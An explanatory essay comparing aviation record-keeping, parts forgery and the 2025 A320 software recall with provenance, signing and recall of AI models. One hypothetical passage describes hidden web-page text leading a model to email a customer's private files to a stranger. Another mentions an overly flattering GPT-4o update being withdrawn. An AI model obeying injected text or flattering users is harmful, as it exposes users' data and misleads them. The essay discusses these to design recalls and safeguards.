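Suppose an airline buys a used engine that contains a disc with a limit of 20,000 flight cycles. The papers show 16,100 cycles, which appears to leave 3,900, but they have a 14-month gap, perhaps because an earlier operator went bankrupt and lost its files. If the disc made eight flights a day throughout those 425 days, it would have accumulated another 3,400 cycles, for a true total of 19,500. The airline could then count on only 500 more cycles, or about two months of flying at the same rate.

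British guidance allows the airline to use the disc on this basis. The CAA's *AMC M.A.305(e)(3) Aircraft continuing airworthiness record system* accepts "conservative methods" for dealing with missing periods, and calls for someone to endorse the supporting documents. The airline should also consider any recommendations on reconstructing the history from the design approval holder, normally the engine's manufacturer. It does not need a release certificate for every past installation and removal.

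The FAA's 2009 letter contains no equivalent method for estimating a gap. This disc seems to be the kind of exception the letter was meant to cover, so the agency could ask for records going back to the factory. The airline might find records of the missing flights in the earlier operator's technical logs or in the files of a workshop that serviced the engine. If the airline could not establish the total number of flights with enough certainty, it would have to retire the disc or persuade the FAA to accept a worst-case estimate.

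The result depends heavily on what the airline assumes about the gap:

| Assumption about the 425 days | Unrecorded cycles | Cycles left |
|---|---|---|
| Eight flights every day | 3,400 | 500 |
| Ten flights every day | 4,250 | None; the disc is 350 over its limit |
| Eight flights a day, with proof that the engine spent 182 days in storage | 1,944 | 1,956 |

Eight flights a day would be a lot for many airliners, but an aircraft that flies between islands could make more. More than about nine a day would put the disc over its limit, so whoever endorses the estimate should ask where the figure of eight came from. In the last row, a single storage record would give the airline 1,456 more usable cycles from the same disc, which is why leasing companies care so much about old paperwork.

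The airline may also be unsure of the limit itself, because some discs have different limits in different engine models. EASA's *Annex I to ED Decision 2021/009/R* (2021) reproduces an older European text that required a full installation history where a part's remaining life depended on the types of engine in which it had flown.

### The AOG Technics forgeries

All of this depends on the documents being genuine. An engine part should come with an authorised release certificate, on which an approved manufacturer or repairer identifies the part and attests to its condition. A workshop buying the part rarely has any other way to learn its history.

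AOG Technics sold more than 60,000 engine parts with forged release certificates between January 2019 and July 2023, according to *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*, published by the UK's Serious Fraud Office (SFO). Most of the parts were for the CFM56, the world's most widely used commercial aircraft engine, which powers older versions of the Boeing 737 and many Airbus A320s. The company's director, Jose Alejandro Zamora Yrala, ran it from his home in Surrey. He altered genuine certificates on his computer and created false shipping memos to suggest that AOG had bought directly from manufacturers such as the French company Safran. He also invented sales and quality managers, whose names appeared on emails and documents.

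Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* reports that the certificates described parts as new or overhauled when they were not. Thousands of the parts were second-hand, according to Aviation Week's *UK Serious Fraud Office Secures Conviction In AOG Technics Case*. AOG's customers included repair shops and other parts suppliers as well as airlines, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures conviction in international aircraft fraud*, so some parts probably changed hands again before anyone fitted them.

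The fraud came to light in 2023, when an engineer at the Portuguese airline TAP became suspicious and the airline asked Safran whether the certificate for one part was authentic. Safran said it was fake and alerted the authorities. The CAA, FAA and EASA then issued safety alerts covering everything AOG had sold, and airlines around the world grounded aircraft while they looked for the parts.

On 1 December 2025 Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading, which has a maximum sentence of ten years, according to Bloomberg's *Director Pleads Guilty to Fraud Over Fake Plane Parts Sales* (2025). A judge at Southwark Crown Court in London sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison on 23 February 2026.

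The SFO's announcement of the sentence gives the number of parts but not the number of engines, which would be hard to establish exactly. The 60,000 parts sold for £6.9 million, or about £115 each, so most were presumably small, and AOG sold many in bulk. A workshop that had bought a bag of bolts would need to know which engine each bolt went into, but it may have recorded only the batch.

The SFO puts the losses to airlines and manufacturers at more than £39.3 million, nearly six times what the parts sold for. A part with a forged certificate may be sound, but an airline that cannot tell has to treat it as suspect, and finding and removing it from inside an engine costs far more than the part itself.

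The scheme lasted more than four years in a heavily documented industry whose checks on incoming parts were poorly suited to catching it. Under EASA's guidance, buyers should inspect a new component physically and verify that its release certificate meets the requirements. But a used part can look new after cleaning, and a certificate made by editing a genuine one has all the right boxes and wording. Asking the company named on the certificate finally exposed the scheme, but doing that by hand for every bolt is too slow.

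### How the door plug lost its bolts

Boeing's problem was a missing document. The 737-9 has openings near the back of the cabin for two extra emergency exits, which airlines need only if they fit many seats. On 737-9s with fewer seats, a panel called a door plug fills each opening. The plug is about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, and four bolts stop it from sliding upwards off the fittings that hold it in the fuselage.

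NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) reconstructs what happened to the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage in Wichita, Kansas, closed the left plug with its bolts in place in July 2023. The fuselage reached Renton on 31 August, and the next day Boeing staff found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. A Spirit supplier had installed the rivets, so Spirit was responsible for replacing them, but only Boeing employees were allowed to remove finished parts to give Spirit access.

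The two companies disagreed over the rivets for more than two weeks. On 6 September a Spirit contract mechanic and a contract inspector recorded that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing inspectors found them "just painted over". Spirit later said that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another he was working on that day.

Boeing staff followed the dispute in a messaging tool called the Shipside Action Tracker, whose entries did not count as production records. On the evening of 17 September, someone warned there that any removal needed a removal record first. At seven the next morning, someone wrote that a mechanic was opening the "door". Investigators found evidence that the plug was open by mid-morning, but Boeing's official manufacturing system contained no removal record.

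A removal record would have withdrawn the inspectors' earlier acceptance of the plug, listed the steps for refitting the plug and its bolts, and required a quality inspector to sign at the end. Without that record, the system still showed the plug as finished and untouched.

The plug was still open late in the afternoon of 19 September. Someone closed it that evening, when no one from the door team, the only staff allowed to close it, was on duty. At about 18:39 an employee sent a colleague a photograph during a discussion about refitting the cabin interior. It shows the plug closed, with bolts missing from all three visible positions. On 20 September a quality inspector signed off the work plan that included the rivets. She told investigators that this involved checking that every step had a signature, but not looking at the aircraft. By then wall panels covered the plug.

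Alaska Airlines took delivery of the aircraft about three months before the accident and did no work that would have involved opening the plug. During earlier flights the plug crept upwards by fractions of an inch, too little for a pilot to notice on a normal walk around the aircraft. On 5 January 2024, the plug came off at around 14,830 feet, about six minutes after flight 1282 took off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely. The plug was found in a Portland neighbourhood two days later, according to NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). Investigators concluded that all four bolts were missing before the plug moved, because the bolt holes had none of the damage the bolts would have caused.

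### What the NTSB found and recommended

The NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give factory staff the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its parts removal process. It also cited ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing cause. None of the staff who gave statements or interviews said they knew who had opened the plug, who had closed it or why there was no record. Boeing kept security video for only 30 days, so the footage was gone by the time of the accident.

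Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long. It listed more cases in which staff did not need a removal record than cases in which they did. Boeing had revised it substantially 11 times between 2013 and 2023, often adding text to address the latest violation, which made it harder to use. The one door-team member with long experience of opening plugs was on leave on 18 and 19 September. The four others whom the NTSB interviewed had less than two years' experience with 737 doors and had never opened a plug. Boeing kept no record of which tasks each of them had learned on the job.

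Boeing and the FAA had earlier warning signs. Between 2018 and 2023, they dealt with 16 compliance issues that mentioned the removal instruction. FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton in the year to September 2023, but none specifically mentioned the instruction. The FAA's systems were poor at identifying repeated problems, and the agency normally destroyed records of closed investigations after five years.

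Boeing searched its records and found 62 cases since 2018 in which staff had opened or removed a door plug during production, all with removal records. Because the search could find only documented openings, it could not show how often workers had skipped the record. Better evidence came from the inspections of 737-9s with door plugs that the FAA ordered after the accident. The bolts were in place on every aircraft that the airlines inspected.

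The NTSB made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing. It asked Boeing to make the removal instruction clear and concise, train staff on it regularly, and document what each worker has learned. It asked the FAA to improve how it tracks recurring violations, keep enforcement and audit records for more than five years, and convene an independent panel to review Boeing's safety culture.

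Several recommendations concern a new plug design that Boeing and Spirit had developed. It adds two devices that hold the plug down even if all four bolts are missing, and workers cannot fit the wall panels until those devices are engaged. Removed bolts hang from cords, so a passer-by can see that they are out. The NTSB wants Boeing to fit the new design to new aircraft once the FAA has certified it, and wants the FAA to require it on existing ones. The new design seems more dependable than another revision of the instruction, because it would work even if nobody had read the instruction.

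### Bills of materials for models and data

In software, a bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. Companies use these lists to find, for example, which of their products contain a code library with a newly discovered flaw. Two of the main formats now cover AI. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, added machine-learning models in 2023.

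An SPDX 3.0 record can give a model's supplier, version, hash, training settings, test metrics and known limitations. A separate record for each dataset can describe how it was collected, what biases it has and whether it contains sensitive personal information. The format can then link the model to the datasets used to train and test it. A CycloneDX list can include a model card. It also has a "pedigree" field for a component's ancestors, so a company that has adapted someone else's model can name the original.

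These lists would be most useful after someone has found a fault. With a complete list of each engine's parts and their suppliers, airlines could have searched for AOG Technics and known within minutes which engines to open. A company could likewise search for a dataset that turned out to contain stolen medical records, or a published model with a hidden flaw. But the search would miss anything left off the lists, and most of the AI fields in SPDX are optional. A developer can leave out an embarrassing dataset, and an outsider usually has no reliable way to recover the full training data from the weights.

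A rough AI counterpart to the disc with missing months is a model that someone trained further without keeping a record. Weights do not wear out, so nobody needs to count how many questions a model has answered. The airline could work out the maximum number of unrecorded cycles because an aircraft can make only so many flights in a day, but nobody can set a similar limit on the effects of unrecorded training, since a small amount can change a model's behaviour considerably. The developer would have to return to the last fully documented version, or test the current one as if it were new.

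### Signing a model

A cryptographic signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has changed it since. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing AI models. The tool computes a hash of every file in the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. A user can detect altered or missing files by hashing the downloaded files and comparing the results with the signed manifest. Developers can use their own keys or a service called Sigstore, which ties each signature to an identity such as an email account and records it in a public log. A company that watches the log can notice if someone else signs in its name.

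Digitally signed certificates would probably have stopped the AOG fraud at the first customer who checked them. Zamora could copy the look of a Safran certificate, but he could not have produced Safran's signature without its key. A computer can check a signature in a fraction of a second, so a workshop could check every delivery, whereas asking Safran by hand was practical only in suspicious cases. Signing works better for AI models than for metal parts, because a model's signature depends on the contents of its files, while a dishonest trader could put a genuine certificate in a box with the wrong bolt.

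Buyers would still have to insist on a signature from the original manufacturer, because AOG could have signed its own documents in the names of its invented quality managers, and those signatures would have passed the check. AI models that pass through several companies have the same problem. If an unknown firm modifies a well-known model and signs it, a valid signature shows who published the files, but not whether the firm is honest or competent.

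Neither tool would have done much about the door plug, because the documents in Boeing's system were authentic and nobody had tampered with them. The record of the rivet repair on 6 September is an even clearer example. A real mechanic had stamped a false statement, and a digital signature would only have confirmed that he made it. Boeing's inspectors found the mistake by looking at the rivets.

| What went wrong | Would a bill of materials help? | Would a signature help? |
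|---|---|---|
| AOG Technics forged release certificates | Yes, in finding the parts afterwards | Yes, if buyers checked for the manufacturer's signature |
| Someone alters a model's files after release | Only if it contains hashes from a trusted source | Yes |
| A part or model has a gap in its history | It may reveal the gap, but cannot fill it | No |
| A mechanic stamped a repair that nobody had done | No | No |
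| Workers opened the door plug without a removal record | Only if someone compared it with the actual aircraft | No |

Something like the last case could happen with an AI system. An engineer switches off a safety filter to investigate a fault, fixes the fault and forgets to switch the filter back on. The weights still have a valid signature, and the bill of materials from the release still lists the filter. If the engineer recorded nothing, nobody reading the documents would have a reason to check the filter. A related problem is that when developers change their models without announcing it, users may see the effects without learning what changed.

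A developer could borrow from Boeing's new plug design and make unrecorded changes difficult to make. It could allow changes to the live product only through one automated system, which would reject any change without a named author, a reason and the required test results. The system would record each change as part of making it, so nobody would have to work through 50 pages to decide whether a record was necessary.

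Engineers will still need a way around such a system during an outage, when people are most likely to forget a step. The developer would therefore also need to regularly generate a new list of components from the running product and compare it with the approved list. Searching the engineers' chat messages would also be worthwhile. At Boeing, the entry about opening the door was in the messaging tool for more than a day before someone closed the plug, but the tool wasn't connected to the inspectors' system.

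## The Airbus A320 flight-control software recall of 2025

In late November 2025, airlines had to find and remove one version of a flight-control program from thousands of Airbus A320-family aircraft over a weekend. Most airlines finished within three days. Their records and the aircraft's computers showed which version each aircraft had, and an earlier version was available to replace the recalled one.

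### The upset and its suspected cause

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to the French accident bureau BEA's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the NTSB's records. The crew diverted to Tampa.

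The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. The elevators on the tail raise and lower the nose, and the ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft. The upset probably occurred as control switched from one ELAC to the other. JetBlue's fault report to the FAA, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, attributed the upset to the second computer. Mechanics replaced it, the system passed its test, and JetBlue cleared the aircraft for service. But if the replacement ran the same software, it had the same weakness, as did the computers on thousands of other aircraft.

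On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. It had traced the vulnerability to software version L104 running on ELAC B computers.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, changing a 0 to a 1. Aircraft systems guard against this mainly through redundancy, for example by having three channels do the same calculation and ignoring a result that differs from the other two. Software can add protection. In the Airbus A380's landing gear system, which Daniels worked on, the program kept three copies of every critical value so that it could detect and repair a corrupted one. An update that adds a function without such safeguards can therefore expose the computer to a hazard that the old version could handle.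 Daniels suspects that this happened with L104, but describes any explanation at this stage as a guess.

The NTSB's investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. According to its preliminary findings, Airbus identified the software's design as a possible contributing factor. Investigators also sent other components to their manufacturers for testing. Thales, the French company that makes the computer, told Reuters that the function in question depended on software it was not responsible for, as Hepher reported. AeroXplorer's *JetBlue Passengers Sue Airbus Over Terrifying Mid-Air Software Glitch* reports that the passengers who sued reject the radiation explanation and allege that the software was fundamentally flawed. Both explanations could be true. Daniels thinks bit flips are probably quite common at cruising altitude, and if so, a flight-control computer should be able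 to tolerate one.

### A weekend of changes

On 28 November, Airbus sent airlines an eight-page notice, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), telling them to return the affected aircraft to the previous software version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA made this compulsory the same day through an emergency airworthiness directive, and the FAA issued its own. Airlines had until 23:59 UTC on 29 November, according to Runway Girl Network (2025). After that, an unmodified aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

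The mechanics first read the part number from each of the two computers. The method then depended on the hardware:

| Type of ELAC B | Part number with L104 | Part number with L103+ | How mechanics changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can load new software | 3945129118 | 3945129117 | Loaded L103+ if the aircraft had the necessary equipment; otherwise replaced both computers |
| Cannot load new software | 3945128224 | 3945128223 | Replaced both computers |

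On aircraft where they could load the software, mechanics carried a device into the cockpit, connected it by cable and updated one computer at a time. They then read the part number again to confirm the change. Airbus estimated three hours of work per aircraft and asked airlines to report back within a week of finishing.

The recall potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half the A320 family in service. American Airlines first counted about 340 of its own, then lowered the count to 209 after Airbus clarified the notice, according to Reuters' *American Airlines cuts number of jets needing Airbus software fix to 209* (2025). By midnight UTC, less than eight hours after Airbus signed the notice, American had fewer than 150 left to fix. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of the 6,000 still needed the fix.

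The FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft covered by its directive might need work, at a labour cost of $255 each, or about $140,000 in total. The estimate excludes parts, for which the FAA had no figures, and cancelled flights. The Colombian airline Avianca stopped selling tickets for travel until 8 December.

*Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Aaj News, describes weaknesses in the process. The notice did not list the serial numbers of affected aircraft, so airlines at first struggled to judge how many of theirs were affected. One major airline did not have enough loading devices to update dozens of aircraft at once. Industry sources said Airbus lacked up-to-date information on which software each aircraft used, because airlines' reports reached it late.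 Airbus's central list was therefore not accurate enough for the recall, which worked because each airline could consult its own records and check the computers directly.

Returning to L103+ removed a fault that, in the worst case, could move the elevators far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure, but airlines also lost the safety improvements in L104. Airbus had developed L104 to make loss of control in flight less likely, according to its *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024). It limited how far a pilot could raise the nose in one of the aircraft's degraded control modes, and kept some protections available after other systems failed.

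### How the directive works

The original directive, EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025), defined the affected computer simply as "ELAC B L104" and the acceptable replacement as "ELAC B L103+". In July 2026, EASA replaced it with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which lists the part numbers. The new directive also accepts later versions that Airbus has approved for installation, so airlines need not stay on L103+.

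Both directives cover A319s, A320s and A321s of every serial number, but divide them into two groups. Group 1 contains aircraft that had an affected configuration when the emergency directive took effect. Their operators had to make the change before the next flight and may not reinstall the affected computer. Group 2 contains all other aircraft, which needed no immediate work. Their operators may not modify them into an affected configuration, which prevents an airline from installing L104 on them later.

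Airlines needed to know each aircraft's model, wingtips and settings, as well as its software version, to tell whether it was affected. Every A320neo, the newer version of the A320, was affected if it had L104. An older A320 with L104 was affected only if it had upturned wingtips called sharklets, or a particular setting for a function that reduces the load on the wings. Airbus revised its notice twice by the end of 29 November to clarify the configurations, which may explain why American's count fell so sharply.

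EASA acted before the cause was proven, based on Airbus's preliminary assessment that a malfunctioning ELAC had possibly contributed to the JetBlue upset. Its directive does not mention solar radiation. The FAA skipped the usual consultation, citing the danger to passengers. It sent its emergency directive directly to every known US owner and operator, then published it in January 2026 and invited comments afterwards. As usual, operators could ask either authority to approve another method of compliance.

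Besides the usual record of compliance with the directive, the file for one of these aircraft might show which revision of the Airbus notice the mechanic followed and which software they loaded on both computers. A buyer ten years later could compare the software entry with the part numbers that the computers report.

Other documents also had to change. Airbus's parts catalogue restricted which units could replace which, and some of those restrictions conflicted with the recall. Airbus told airlines to disregard the conflicting restrictions until it could amend them. The July directive also gave operators seven days from 22 July 2026 to amend the flight manuals of Group 1 aircraft, so that pilots would have instructions for the configuration they were flying.

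### The records behind a part number

A part number is useful in a recall only if it always refers to the same software. The main standard for achieving this is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has no legal force of its own, but the FAA and EASA accept it as a way to show that airborne software meets their rules. Its requirements increase with the harm a failure could cause, from level E, for software with no effect on safety, to level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

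Under DO-178C, developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the test results (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*). For L104, an engineer should be able to start from the requirement to limit the nose-up angle and find the relevant code and test results. Engineers can also follow the links from code back to requirements, which helps them find any line that has no requirement behind it.

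The developer also writes a software configuration index, which identifies the exact version of every source file and of the finished program. It includes instructions for building the program from the source files and a way to check that a copy is not corrupted. A companion index lists the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program), the test equipment and the other tools the developer used. Someone with both indexes and the archived files should be able to rebuild the same program years later. The developer submits the configuration index to the authority, along with the original plan for the work and a summary of how it went, and keeps the more detailed records available for inspection.

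L103+ was therefore still available as a finished product with its own tests and part numbers, so Airbus did not have to write and certify new software over a weekend. These records are much less useful for finding dangers nobody thought of. If no requirement stated that a new function must survive a corrupted value, every requirement could have a passing test and the function could still fail when it received one.

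Nobody can trace a neural network's weights to requirements in this way, because training sets them all together, but a developer can still keep them under version control. Durand and colleagues propose that an applicant should at least be able to trace the model's architecture, training settings and weights, and the dataset used to certify it. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) also includes the code that runs the model among the things that determine its behaviour. With those records, an authority could at least specify which model it wanted withdrawn, and a developer could restore an earlier one.

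### What an order for an AI model would need

Suppose a company releases version 7 of a language model, and researchers find that hidden text on a web page can make it email a customer's private files to a stranger. The fault matters only if the model can both read web pages and send email. Like the A320 directive, a regulator's order would have to define the affected configuration as a combination, in this case the hash of the model's weights and the permissions that make the fault dangerous.

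The order could then require every operator to return to version 6 or disable email by a stated time, and forbid anyone to give version 7 access to email again. It should allow other remedies if an operator can show that they work. Operators might also need an exception, like the one that let A320s fly without passengers, to run version 7 on test data away from customers while they investigate. To show compliance, an operator would record the new configuration and the results of a specified test for the fault.

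The company can return to version 6 only if it has kept that version's weights, system prompt, filters and numerical code. It should also test version 6 again before restoring it, because attackers may have found new methods since its release. Like L103+, version 6 may lack later safety improvements.

The order would be much easier to carry out on a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, than on an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download:

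| What the order needs | A320 recall | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to identify affected copies | Part number and aircraft configuration | Provider's deployment records | Hash for exact copies; no reliable identifier for modified ones |
| Someone to carry it out | Each airline | Mainly the provider | Everyone who runs a copy |
| A way to reach them | Authorities' lists of owners and operators | Provider's own staff and customer contacts | Public notices and download sites |
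| A safe replacement | L103+ | An archived version | An archived version, if users choose to install it |
| Proof of the change | Maintenance entry and part number on the computer | Provider's logs, ideally checked by an auditor | Each user's own records, if they exist |

OpenAI replaced a hosted model centrally in April 2025, withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o within days. A provider carrying out an order would still have to find any copies it does not serve itself, such as those on a cloud partner's servers, and any customers it has allowed to stay on a fixed version. Verification would be harder than on an aircraft, where a mechanic can read the part number from an ELAC. An outside auditor usually cannot inspect a provider's servers and would have to rely on the provider's logs or send the model test questions.

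### Finding an open model's descendants

People can change an open-weight model after downloading it. A company may fine-tune it, which means training it further on the company's own data, or store its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Hobbyists merge models by combining their weights. Each modified model has a new hash and often a new name, as if airlines could rewrite the software in an ELAC, put their own part number on it and give copies to other airlines.

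Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, lets uploaders state which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models on the site, uses such information to draw family trees. Documentation tends to become shorter and more reliant on templates with each generation. Licences also tend to become more permissive, often in breach of the original model's terms. These trees would be a sensible place to begin a recall, but they depend on what uploaders choose to disclose, and disclosure seems to get worse further from the original model.

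Researchers have also tried to establish ancestry without relying on the uploader. Training normally starts from random weights, and traces of them survive further training. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang used these traces to test whether two models had started from the same random weights. They tested all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Another version of their test is designed to work even if someone has altered the architecture or tried to disguise the model. It could detect, for instance, which parts of Llama 3.1 Meta had reused in a smaller model.

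This requires the weights of both models, and a company that has built a private product on an open model may refuse to provide them. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, describes a test that needs only the models' answers. It checks whether two models respond more alike than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, the test found between 80 and 90% of the true descendants, and 90 to 95% of the models it identified as descendants were correctly identified. At that rate, it would miss 100 to 200 descendants of a faulty model that had 1,000. False alarms could also be a larger problem in a search of a whole site, where nearly all the models would be unrelated to the faulty one. The largest models in the study had four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open-weight models.

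Both methods also need a suspected copy to compare with the original, so neither can find a modified copy on a company's internal servers if nobody outside knows it exists. A regulator could solve part of this problem by placing the duty on whoever operates the model, as aviation does. EASA's directive forbids anyone to fly an affected aircraft except as it allows, so an airline cannot leave the problem to Airbus. A company that uses an open-weight model could likewise be required to know which models it was derived from and check them against published orders. Honest companies would probably comply, particularly if their customers or insurers asked for proof.

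A company that found it was running a descendant of the faulty model would still have to test it, because further training might have removed the fault or made it worse. The replacement named in the order would also lack whatever the company had added. Airlines could all install the same L103+ software, but the company might have to repeat its own training on a corrected model and then test the result as a new product.

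## Europe's proposed aviation rules for machine learning

DO-178C required the programmers who wrote the A320 software that Airbus recalled in 2025 to link each requirement to the code that meets it. Nobody can make those links for a component that learned its task from data, such as a camera system that detects the runway. European regulators have spent several years working out what evidence they could accept instead.

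The latest finished guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is Issue 02 of a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), which lists numbered objectives for an applicant to meet. The levels describe how much authority the AI has. A Level 1 system helps a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. A Level 2 system can also act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. Level 3 systems, which Issue 02 does not cover, act with remote supervision or none. The paper isn't law, but EASA can refer to it in individual projects while it prepares binding rules.

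### Why nobody can trace requirements to weights

An engineer could point to the lines of conventional code that help a landing aid recognise a runway in light rain, but in a neural network the same weights help to recognise runways in all kinds of weather. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) quotes an earlier EASA study that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic".

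Engineers cannot search a neural network for weights that serve no requirement, as they can with lines of code under DO-178C, so unintended behaviour is harder to rule out.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains the problem by noting that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it. An authority that wants to understand the model therefore has to examine that data and process. Zietsman attributes part of the problem to randomness, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. This is true of most chatbots, but randomness isn't the main difficulty in aviation. A frozen runway detector can give the same output for the same image every time, and its weights still cannot be traced to requirements.

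### Evidence about data and training

EASA calls its substitute "learning assurance". The applicant must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. It must also show that the component meets its requirements, works under difficult conditions and performs well enough on new data.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through tests. In a 2020 project with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops AI for aircraft, EASA adapted the V into a W by adding stages for preparing data, training the model and checking the result. The applicant then builds the trained model into aircraft software or hardware and tests it again.

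The applicant begins by defining the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. For a camera-based landing aid, these could include the weather, the time of day, and the image's brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Some limits may depend on others. For example, the camera might have to recognise a runway from five kilometres away in clear air but only two in haze.

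The applicant then sets requirements for the data, including its origin, accuracy and labelling, and how well it represents those conditions. It divides the data into a training set, which adjusts the weights, a validation set, which helps developers choose between versions, and a test set, which measures final performance. A model could score well by memorising photographs that appear in both the training and test sets, so EASA wants the sets to be independent. It may allow some overlap for less critical functions.

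EASA suggests checking that testing was broad enough by covering every pair of operating parameters. If a landing aid had ten parameters, each divided into five bands, there would be 45 pairs and 1,125 combinations of bands to cover. Covering every combination of all ten parameters would take nearly ten million tests. Covering pairs is a reasonable compromise, but it could miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as a low sun, a wet runway and a vibrating camera.

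Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that statistical testing alone is not enough, because no finite test set can establish correct behaviour across a large range of inputs. They avoid the problem in a simplified collision-avoidance system by checking every case. The system's designers had already calculated a table of the right manoeuvre for each situation on a grid, but full versions of such tables are too large for current aircraft computers. Christensen and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce the table, checked them against every entry, and stored the entries the networks got wrong in a separate list. In the best configurations, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the table, and the list corrected the rest.

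This gives much stronger evidence than sampling, at least for the points on the grid. But it requires a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for photographs of runways, let alone for questions to a chatbot.

Because testing usually leaves some doubt, EASA also wants the system to monitor itself in use. The system should estimate its confidence in each output and detect when inputs fall outside the operational design domain or outputs fall outside the expected performance. An applicant that cannot fully meet the objectives because the model is too opaque may have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

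### Training data under change control

Objective CM-01 applies the usual configuration management principles to a learned component. The applicant must identify the configuration items, give them version numbers, control changes, record problems and archive everything for a set period. EASA expects the items to include the collected data, the training, validation and test sets used for the frozen model, and all the tools that transformed the data.

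Keeping the collected data as well as the final data sets could help investigators after an accident. If developers had removed the blurred photographs before training, investigators could discover this by comparing the two. The training set alone would show that the model had never learned from a blurred photograph, but not that developers had removed them.

EASA also lists reproducibility among the principles. An applicant could rebuild the data sets exactly from the archived data and tools, but not the weights, so it would have to archive those too.

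The developer of a large language model would find CM-01 demanding. The model's training data can run to trillions of words, much of it from websites whose owners may later object to its use. If the developer had to delete some of the text, it could keep hashes and a description of that text. An investigator could then confirm whether a particular document had been in the training set, but could no longer read the full set to find out what the model had learned from.

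### Which evidence to renew after a change

Issue 02 includes a table of the objectives an applicant must meet again after four kinds of change. EASA's example of a change of installation is a function approved for one airport that someone wants to use at another. In a change of application, a model that detects aircraft might be reused to detect drones. A change of development environment could be a newer version of the training software. The fourth kind is a change of inference platform, which is the hardware and software that run the finished model.

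The table covers 54 objectives for a model trained on labelled examples. This is a condensed version:

| Evidence | New installation | New application | New development environment | New inference platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Revise its limits | Redo | Reuse | Reuse |
| Data collection and labelling | Redo | Redo | Reuse | Reuse |
| Training and tests of the trained model | Redo most | Redo | Redo | Reuse |
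| Conversion and tests on the aircraft's hardware | Redo nearly all | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| Monitoring and data recording | Redo | Redo | Redo | Redo |
| Objectives that apply again | Up to 42 | Up to 54 | 38 | 25 |

Two further checks, which confirm that the testing is complete, apply after every change.

EASA's proposed rules make every training objective apply again when a developer changes the training software, even though the data and the purpose stay the same. This seems right, because tests of the old weights would provide little evidence about the retrained ones.

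None of these categories exactly fits retraining a model on newer data for the same purpose, which AI developers do all the time. The closest is probably a new installation, because the applicant has to collect data, train and test again but can keep much of the original design. A developer that releases a new version every month would have to repeat most of the work each time.

### Moving a model to a new chip

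Suppose the landing aid's processor goes out of production, and the manufacturer has to move the model to a different chip. The weights would not change, so the manufacturer could reuse its evidence about training. It would not need to collect or label more photographs, though it would have to confirm that the existing data sets were still appropriate.

The manufacturer would first revise the component's architecture and requirements for the new chip, including how far the outputs may differ from those of the trained model. It would then convert the model into a form the chip can run. EASA wants the manufacturer to identify every conversion step and confirm that none changes the model's behaviour by more than the agreed tolerances.

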